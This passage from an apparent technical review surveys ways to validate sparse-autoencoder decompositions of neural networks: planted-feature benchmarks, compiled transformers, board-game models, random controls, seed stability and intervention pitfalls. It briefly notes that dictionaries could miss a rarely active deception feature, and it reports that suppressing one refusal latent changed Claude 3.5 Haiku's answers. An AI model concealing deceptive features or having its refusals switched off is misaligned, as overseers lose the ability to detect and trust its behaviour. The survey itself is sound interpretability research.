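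The scores are also not directly comparable. Korznikov and colleagues let one latent count as the match for several features, while *SynthSAEBench* pairs latents with features one to one when it compares directions. This difference matters most when the true directions are similar to each other. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) includes a small test with 16 features in eight dimensions, where each feature's direction can mix a random direction of its own with one that all 16 share. At the stronger setting, the shared direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.84 with a typical feature. A dictionary containing only the shared direction could therefore meet the 0.8 standard for most of the features without distinguishing any of them.

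### Networks that follow a known program

Planted activations aren't computed by a network, so to test methods that explain how a network works, researchers need a network whose algorithm they know. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer.

One of their programs calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x" at each position in a text. For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, one layer marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position. The activation has 14 dimensions: 12 represent the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. Every variable in a compiled program keeps its own dimensions throughout the network, at right angles to those of all the other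 variables.

This tidiness makes compiled networks easy to analyze. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover programs from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. Many of its answers were therefore different programs with the same behavior, which Thurnherr and Riesen accept as valid.

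Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are too unlike trained ones to be a fair test, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. Lindner and colleagues had partly addressed this by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions, which made the networks drop unneeded features and store less important ones in superposition. But Gupta and colleagues point out that the parts of the network that are completely zero stay zero after compression.

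They instead train a transformer to follow a known circuit. They assign each step of the circuit to a particular part of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they apply interchange interventions to both the network and the circuit, and penalize the network when the two outputs differ.

This procedure alone allows hidden computation in the unassigned parts. For example, one unassigned part could add the input to the output while another subtracts it. The two cancel, so every test of the assigned parts succeeds even though the unassigned parts perform computation that the circuit leaves out. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of unassigned parts and penalize any change in the output.

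They made 86 transformers this way and tested five methods of finding circuits on 16 of them. One method, ACDC, tests connections by removing them and keeps those whose removal matters. It clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns a mask over the network's parts, though an earlier comparison on circuits people had worked out by hand found little difference between the two. A method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes) did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

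The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of ordinary networks, but they are unusual in other ways. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks followed the circuit perfectly, and the small gradients may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Each network also performs only one task, so Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders, because there are too few features for the results to mean much.

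### Models that learned board games

Board games allow tests on networks that were not forced to follow a set design. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. The training data included neither the rules nor the board. Othello has far too many possible games to memorize, so predicting legal moves well requires something like knowledge of the position.

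Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on that model and more than 500 on a similar chess model. The chess model had learned from 16 million human games and produced a legal move 99.8% of the time. Their main reference features were facts about single squares, such as whether a white knight is on f3. Chess has 768 of these (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128.

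They used two measures:

- **Coverage** takes the F1 of the best latent for each fact and averages over all the facts.
- **Board reconstruction** uses one set of games to find latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some fact, then uses only those latents to rebuild the positions in new games.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
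| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be low when reconstruction is high because a fact may be spread over several latents. If one latent detects a knight on f3 only when White has castled, and another only when White hasn't, each might catch half of the cases with no false alarms. Each would then have an F1 of 0.67, but together they would always be right. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the goal is to recover the position or to find one latent per fact.

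The very low scores on the random model are good evidence that the autoencoders captured something the trained model had learned. The probes' scores show that the autoencoders still missed some of the information. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents also scored better on these measures than those with 4,096, a difference that didn't appear in the usual scores, which are based on sparsity and on how well reconstructions preserve the model's predictions.

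Scores can be misleading even when the right features are known. Shi and colleagues note that the reconstruction score reached 0.52 in the chess model's first layer, where probes find little information about the board. Pieces often stay on their starting squares, so a method can get them right without tracking the game. When the researchers left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01.

Researchers can also choose the wrong reference features. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually tracked facts relative to the player about to move, such as "my king" instead of "the white king", so they used only positions just before White's move. If they had mixed both players' turns and looked for "white king", they would have scored good latents as failures.

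*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) raises doubt about whether such results apply to language. It found that dictionaries for an Othello model used far more entries at once than those for language models do, probably because describing a full board takes many facts.

### A dictionary built from known attributes

Nobody can list all the features of a real language model, but researchers can sometimes work out which facts matter for one task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, excludes it and copies the other one.

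Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. They computed a feature for "the other name is Mary" by averaging the activations over all sentences where this was true and subtracting the average over all sentences. Adding a sentence's three features to the overall average gave a good approximation of its activation.

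They could also edit the activations, for example changing Mary to Anna by subtracting the Mary feature and adding the Anna feature. More than 80% of the time, the model then gave the same answer as when they replaced the activation with one from a sentence that really contained Anna. This supports treating the dictionary as a reference, though it isn't ground truth in the same sense as planted features.

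They then tried the same edits with sparse autoencoders. To avoid favoring their own attributes, a program chose which latents to remove and add for each sentence, regardless of what the latents meant. Autoencoders trained only on sentences of this type could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the other name, with two to six latents. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more, and some edits replaced almost the whole reconstruction. But both kinds had many latents with clear interpretations that fit the known circuit.

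In one attention head, the repeated name and the other name affect the answer about equally, but the autoencoders learned latents for many of the other names and very few of the repeated ones. The features for the repeated names were slightly weaker. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the features for the other names, the autoencoders learned latents for more of the repeated names, so small differences in strength can determine which of two equally important attributes an autoencoder represents. The researchers didn't tune their autoencoders exhaustively, and better training might narrow the gap.

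### What follows for a large model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a method that fails on their benchmark is unlikely to work on real language models, because every feature in the benchmark is a direction, as autoencoders assume. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument about circuits, and Jonas and Kording make it about chips and brains. The argument holds only if the test is easier than the real problem in every way that matters. That isn't certain when the test uses a layer with 32 features per dimension, a board game that needs many features at once, or a network with unusually small gradients. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated.

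Autoencoders do badly in the planted-feature tests even though all the features there are directions. Their defenders therefore can't excuse poor results on language models just by saying that some features in those models aren't directions. However, the tests don't show that real features are directions.

Smith worried that a catalog of features might miss one for deceiving users. In the test with unequal frequencies, autoencoders left out rarely active features, so they could also miss a deception feature if it were rarely active. Not finding one in a large model's dictionary would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

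Passing a test with known features suggests only that the method can find features of that kind under those conditions. TopK's score fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the frequencies changed, so a good score on one artificial dataset may not carry over even to a similar one. The chess result is more reassuring because the network learned its own representation and a control with random weights failed the test. But researchers could check the chess features against a list of 768 facts, and no such list exists for ordinary text.

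*SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns from language models, including Matryoshka's good latents and poor reconstructions. This is some evidence that its comparisons between methods carry over to language models. However, the benchmark includes correlation and hierarchy partly because autoencoders were already known to struggle with them, which makes this evidence weaker than it seems.

Researchers can also use planted features to test the substitute scores they use on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared several such scores with true recovery. Shi and colleagues found that single latents detected named features with over 99% accuracy, while the average cosine similarity between latents and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another score measures whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property. On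 that score, a perfect dictionary, made of 4,096 planted features with their exact strengths, ranked below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

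## How can a decomposition be checked when the right features are unknown?

When the correct features are unknown, researchers use indirect checks, such as measuring how well a dictionary reconstructs activations or whether changing a latent changes the output. Each check supports some claims about a feature but not others, and Shi and colleagues distinguish six such claims. The table below applies them to a network that predicts whether the pavement is slippery, using invented results. Each result supports the claim in its own row but not the claim in the next row.

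| Claim | What it requires | A result that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some readout of the layer predicts the property better than a guess that ignores the layer | The layer stores rain minus sprinkler as a single number, and the best linear readout of rain has an R² of only 0.5 |
| Accessibility | A readout of a stated type recovers the property to a stated accuracy | The layer stores rain at 0° and the sprinkler at 120°. A linear probe reads rain perfectly, but its weights point at 30° |
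| Identification | The method recovers the direction itself, up to order, sign and scale | A dictionary has the right directions for rain and the sprinkler but no entry for frost, so the network fails on icy days when it runs on the rebuilt activations |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when the rebuilt activation replaces the original | The layer stores both rain and wetness, but later layers read only wetness, so changing the rain latent does nothing |
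| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behavior through the claimed route | Changing rain or the sprinkler alone has the effect one would expect from "rain or sprinkler", but the network adds the two up when both are on |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the effects of changes that it wasn't fitted to | (This is the strongest claim) |

The probe for rain points at 30° because it has to be at right angles to the sprinkler's direction, so that the sprinkler doesn't affect its readings. Those readings are all correct, but the probe's weights don't match the network's own direction for rain.

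Shi and colleagues don't treat the six claims as a strict hierarchy in which each claim requires the previous one. For example, a dictionary might merge "rain" and "sprinkler" into one latent and so identify neither feature. If changing that latent changes the output just as its label suggests, that is still evidence of causal deployment.

### Descriptions that fit random directions

Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues tested descriptions based on the most active inputs, using BERT, an early language model from Google. They took sentences from four text collections, selected those with the highest values on a single coordinate of BERT's final layer, and asked people to look for a pattern.

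People found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions from three collections.

Automatic naming scores are stricter, because the description has to predict activity on other passages. But a description can predict well without describing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread.

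For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents. It then used each description to judge whether the marked words in a passage activated that latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Random networks scored noticeably worse than trained ones only for smaller models, such as the one with 70 million weights.

The score does measure something, because it fell almost to chance in another control, where Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. When each word keeps the same vector, even a random network responds consistently to "rain", so an SAE can find a latent for "rain" and a language model can describe it correctly. But that description reflects the vocabulary, not anything the network has learned.

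Heap and colleagues found that a simple measure, the entropy of a latent's activity across different words, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. A latent that responds only to "rain" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to "rain", "storm", "umbrella" and "puddle" has 2 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it tended to stay low.

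In the chess experiments, however, SAEs trained on a random model scored far below those trained on the real one. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because single words are already rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept needn't be rare. So a random network is a harder baseline to beat on text than on chess.

### Dictionaries that barely learned their directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and restricted the dictionary. They trained BatchTopK and other autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and made three restricted versions of each. The first kept the latents' directions fixed at random values. The second kept the encoder weights fixed at random values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. The third and least restricted version let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from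 its random starting point.

| BatchTopK dictionary, about 160 latents active | Variance explained | Detecting a named concept with one latent | Editing one fact and leaving others alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions stay within 37° of random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The version with nearly random directions had a naming score of 0.88, and the fully trained version had 0.90. Random guessing would score 0.5 on detection. After a typical edit, the model outputs that Paris is in Japan but still outputs that Parisians speak French.

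The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction is almost never within 37 degrees of any particular target. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of getting that close even once in 73,728 random attempts is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so the nearly random dictionary almost certainly doesn't contain the network's own directions. Its good scores probably come from the encoder learning to pick useful combinations from a very large random collection. Some of the dictionary's many latents will also match any given concept by luck.

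This is strong evidence that such scores don't prove identification, but it doesn't show that training achieves nothing. The fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. At the two other sites that Korznikov and colleagues tested, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing, so the test couldn't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones there. Shi and colleagues also note that a dictionary with random directions did markedly worse than trained ones in the sentence-completion task of Makelov and colleagues, so tests built around a specific task may be harder to pass by luck.

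### Do two training runs find the same features?

An SAE's training starts from random numbers set by a seed, so a researcher can train it again with a different seed and see whether the same latents come back. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, using the same data in the same order.

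The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one run might correspond to latent 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one run with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of one run's latents still had no counterpart in any other run.

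Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. One, with a naming score of 0.91, responded to "the" and other common words in legal language. Its closest partner in the other run mostly responded to punctuation and short joining words. A single run therefore misses features that look sensible. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

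Agreement between dictionaries fell as they got larger and rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones. Shi and colleagues report that when Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries with only 3,072 latents each, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is also a lenient threshold, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Suppose one run finds formality and cheerfulness, and another finds the two equal mixtures of them described in the section on identifiability. Each mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each original, so the two runs would count as agreeing completely.

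Unstable latents can still reflect reproducible structure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that each latent would reappear in a new run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details. But groups of unstable latents covered the same low-dimensional regions of activation space from run to run, even though each run divided those regions differently.

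Researchers can also test whether matched latents have the same effect on the output when removed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes that studies report how many matched pairs pass this test, alongside how many point in similar directions. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose between layers 6 and 11.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence if something other than the data caused it. Shi and colleagues describe a type of dictionary that seemed very stable because every run started from the same point. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs independent starting points in 2026, this type of dictionary had no advantage.

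### Mistakes that every run prefers

Even independent runs can agree on the wrong answer if the training objective rewards it. Suppose that over 100 days, it rains on 50, the sprinkler alone wets the pavement on 20, and the pavement stays dry on 30. Rain always wets the pavement. A layer stores wetness and rain in two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1.

A dictionary with one latent for each feature rebuilds every activation exactly. Two latents are active on each of the 50 rainy days and one on each of the 20 sprinkler days, all with a strength of 1, so the strengths add up to 2 × 50 + 20 = 120. Another dictionary replaces the rain latent with one that points halfway between the rain and wetness directions. It also rebuilds every activation exactly, but on rainy days only the new latent is active, with a strength of 1.41. The strengths now add up to 1.41 × 50 + 20, or about 91,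 so the sparsity penalty favors the second dictionary.

This is absorption. The "wetness" latent is active on only 20 of the 70 wet days, but "wet pavement" still looks like a perfect label for it because the latent is never active on a dry day.

Shi and colleagues describe a case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a separate latent for that word replaced it. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the right first letter by more than 6 on the model's internal scale, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The evidence for this word is convincing, but the wider estimates, with average absorption rates of up to about 35%, depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand and cover only spelling.

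Splitting is the opposite problem, in which several latents share one feature. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents, for a wide range of sparsity penalties. Finding narrower latents in a larger dictionary is therefore not enough to conclude that the network makes those finer distinctions.

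Leask and colleagues asked whether latents could be the basic units of a network, which they defined as a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variation in those directions using about four latents for each. For example, a "sprinkler" latent might break down into gardens, water and machinery. They also took latents that a smaller dictionary lacked from a larger one and added them to the smaller one, which reduced its error by about 10%. These results suggest that dictionary latents aren't basic units, but Shi and colleagues caution that Leask and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the pieces.

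### What the rebuilt activations leave out

Researchers test functional substitution by running the network on the rebuilt activations and measuring how much worse its predictions become. The score depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose the average prediction loss is 3.0 normally and 3.3 with the rebuilt activations. If replacing the layer's activations with zeros raises the loss to 10, the dictionary has avoided 96% of the possible increase. If replacing them with their average raises it to 4, the dictionary has avoided only 70%. Published studies use both baselines, so their scores aren't interchangeable.

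Graphs made from transcoders have a related problem, because they rely on error terms to match the model's output. Shi and colleagues report that in a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, ran through these terms, compared with 63% for ordinary transcoders of the same total size. The Anthropic researchers who applied such graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

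Explained variance can miss what matters because a small part of an activation may have most of the effect. In another 2026 report, Gurnee and colleagues found directions along which small changes most affect the model's chance of producing each word. The best 16 of these directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept's representation. Swapping this small part for the matching part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when everything else was swapped instead. Shi and colleagues note that nobody seems to have replicated this result, which came from models that outsiders can't examine.

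### When an intervention misleads

Intervening on a network may produce an effect unrelated to how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described such a case in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion.

The section on identifiability gave a small example of this, in which later layers ignored the neuron that recorded rain. Copying a value from a rainy day into a dry one still changed the output, but only because the copy moved a second neuron to 0.5, a value it never has on a real day.

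Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported this pattern in language models completing sentences about two people and recalling facts. One way to catch it is to split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and copy only the first part. In the example, only the second neuron remains, and it is 0 on both kinds of day, so the copy changes nothing.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covered explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the cases in real models to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their interventions. The reply weakens the claim that the method is at fault, but it doesn't remove the problem in the two-neuron example. Researchers can guard against that problem by checking that an edited activation resembles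 ones the network produces on its own.

A latent can also have the right direction but be useless for interventions because it never activates when its feature is present. Shi and colleagues report that Bal (2026) planted known features and examined 22 latents whose directions almost perfectly matched planted features. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 were inactive whenever their feature was present, and in a degraded dictionary, up to 17 were.

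Suppressing a latent may also have side effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in one set. When Anthropic researchers added harmful intent to the questions, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, and suppressing a single refusal latent brought it back to 93%. This is good evidence that the latent matters for these questions, but the researchers didn't report a broad test of what else the suppression changed.

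A study of image generators shows why such tests are necessary. Cassano and colleagues used SAE latents to remove concepts from generated pictures, and 43–61% of the results had visible defects, compared with 1–2% for the original generators. In one system, the latents located the concept correctly, but changing their values damaged the picture. Using them only to locate the concept, and then replacing the affected patches, cut the defect rate from 57% to 16%.

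### Comparing dictionaries with simpler methods

Some researchers test whether a dictionary helps with a practical task instead of asking which features are real. Such a test is informative only if it compares the dictionary with the simplest method that might work. Shi and colleagues describe AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that covers 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Probes trained on labeled examples and a method that simply subtracts average activations both detected concepts better than SAE latents did.

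AxBench also tested steering, which means pushing a model toward a concept. A language model rated each answer on how fluent it was, whether it followed the instructions, and whether the concept was present. The benchmark combined the three ratings into a score from 0 to 2, which is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
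| Training a small adjustment to the activations | 0.543 |
| Adding the difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Activating an SAE latent | 0.165 |

These scores partly reflect how the benchmark chose the latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled examples to choose and name the latents, steering with SAEs came close to a fine-tuning method but still did worse than prompting.

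Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs in conditions that might favor them, such as scarce data, mislabeled examples, very uneven classes and test data unlike the training data. Logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average than SAE-based probes in every condition. In March 2025, Smith and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes also beat SAE-based ones at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, especially on kinds of requests absent from the training data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

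In all of these detection tests, the researcher already knew what to look for. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued later in 2025 that dictionaries are a poor way to act on known concepts but a good way to discover unknown ones. Evidence for the second claim comes from Rajiv Movva and colleagues, who trained SAEs on numerical representations of texts and used the latents to suggest what distinguishes, for example, popular headlines from unpopular ones. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods. This shows that dictionaries can suggest patterns in text worth testing, but not that the network that produced the representations uses those patterns.

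In a demonstration closer to interpretability, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people's professions from short biographies, using data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. For a small Pythia model, a person then read descriptions of the 67 SAE latents that most affected the classifier and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random latents left it at 24%. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the latents judged irrelevant raised it only from 18% to 50%. The method needed no examples that separated gender from profession, but a person had to recognize which latents were irrelevant.

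### Can the account predict something new?

Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest claim to test because an explanation must predict changes that nobody used to build it. Shi and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment from Anthropic in May 2026. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five transcoder latents with similar descriptions but different effects on the output. A language model had to work out which latent in each group would steer a given prompt. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

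When given only the text that activated each latent most, the language model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Replacing the list of words that each latent promotes with the latent's connections to later latents improved the score from 0.446 to 0.381, and using all three kinds of information gave 0.355. So the connections contained information about the latents' effects that the descriptions lacked, but the predictions were still poor.

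### What would a correct decomposition be?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to define correctness directly. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the network's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs.

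The two ways of computing XOR in the section on identifiability illustrate the difference between behavioral and explanatory faithfulness, because both always give the right output. The values of "A or B" and "A and B" are the same whether only A or only B is on, while the values of "A and not B" and "B and not A" swap. If the values of a network's units also swapped between these two inputs, an explanation based on "A or B" would be behaviorally but not explanatorily faithful.

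Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, contained in its own computation, which gives researchers a target. But checking an explanation against the network requires translating activations into the explanation's variables. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation will match almost any algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues found many matches even without such flexibility. How much the definition rules out therefore depends on how tightly the translation is limited. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that interpretability relies on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalize well.

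*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that is easier to test. When a classifier is divided into components, the components together must agree with the original near its decision boundaries, where a small change in the input changes the answer. The components must also differ enough from one another, and each must be noticeably smaller than the original. Without these last two conditions, a copy of the whole network would pass.

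A decomposed model can agree with the original on nearly all test data and still have a different decision boundary. Suppose a classifier calls the pavement slippery if its wetness estimate is above 0.50, and the decomposed version does so above 0.55. If only 2% of test days have estimates between 0.4 and 0.6, spread evenly over that range, the two disagree on a quarter of those days but only 0.5% of all days. Lee and colleagues found that language models had largely the same decision boundaries after decomposition, while image models often didn't.

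This is a stricter form of functional substitution than matching average accuracy. It doesn't establish mechanistic faithfulness, because the components could agree with the original on every input and still calculate the answer differently. The definition also applies only to classifiers, and its components correspond to groups of classes rather than features.

### A minimal protocol

Korznikov and colleagues recommend a short checklist for new kinds of SAE: train the three handicapped versions alongside the candidate, evaluate all of them in the same way, use several seeds, and report the gap on each measure separately. Combined with the other checks above, this gives a protocol that a small team could run on one layer of a language model:

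1. Write down the claim before training anything, including which of the six kinds it is and what result would count against it.
2. Train the candidate and the three handicapped versions with three seeds each, on the same data. Train the candidate on a copy of the language model with random weights as well.
3. Match latents across seeds by direction and by their effect on the output. Report the ones that don't match, and check whether groups of them cover the same region.
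4. Test each important label on new text in both directions. Count how often the latent is active without the concept, and how often the concept appears while the latent is off, since absorption shows up only in the second count.
5. Run the language model on the rebuilt activations, and compare the damage with what happens when the layer's average replaces them.
6. Change the latents, and repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size. Check that the edited activations are within the normal range and that unrelated abilities survive.
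7. If the purpose is practical, compare the result with a prompt and with a linear probe trained on the same examples.
8. Have someone use the account to predict the effects of interventions that nobody has tried yet, and score the predictions against chance.

Small gaps between scores may be noise. In an audit of common benchmarks, Shi and colleagues found that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least about four times the standard deviation of repeated scoring. That standard deviation was 0.2% of the score for some benchmarks and 23% for others.

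Someone who wants only to claim that a layer represents a property can skip most of the list, but still needs the random network as a control. The checks take little computing by the standards of the field. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each dictionary, so a candidate and its three handicapped versions, with three seeds each, would take about six days. Predicting new interventions is likely to take longer, because people have to study the latents first.
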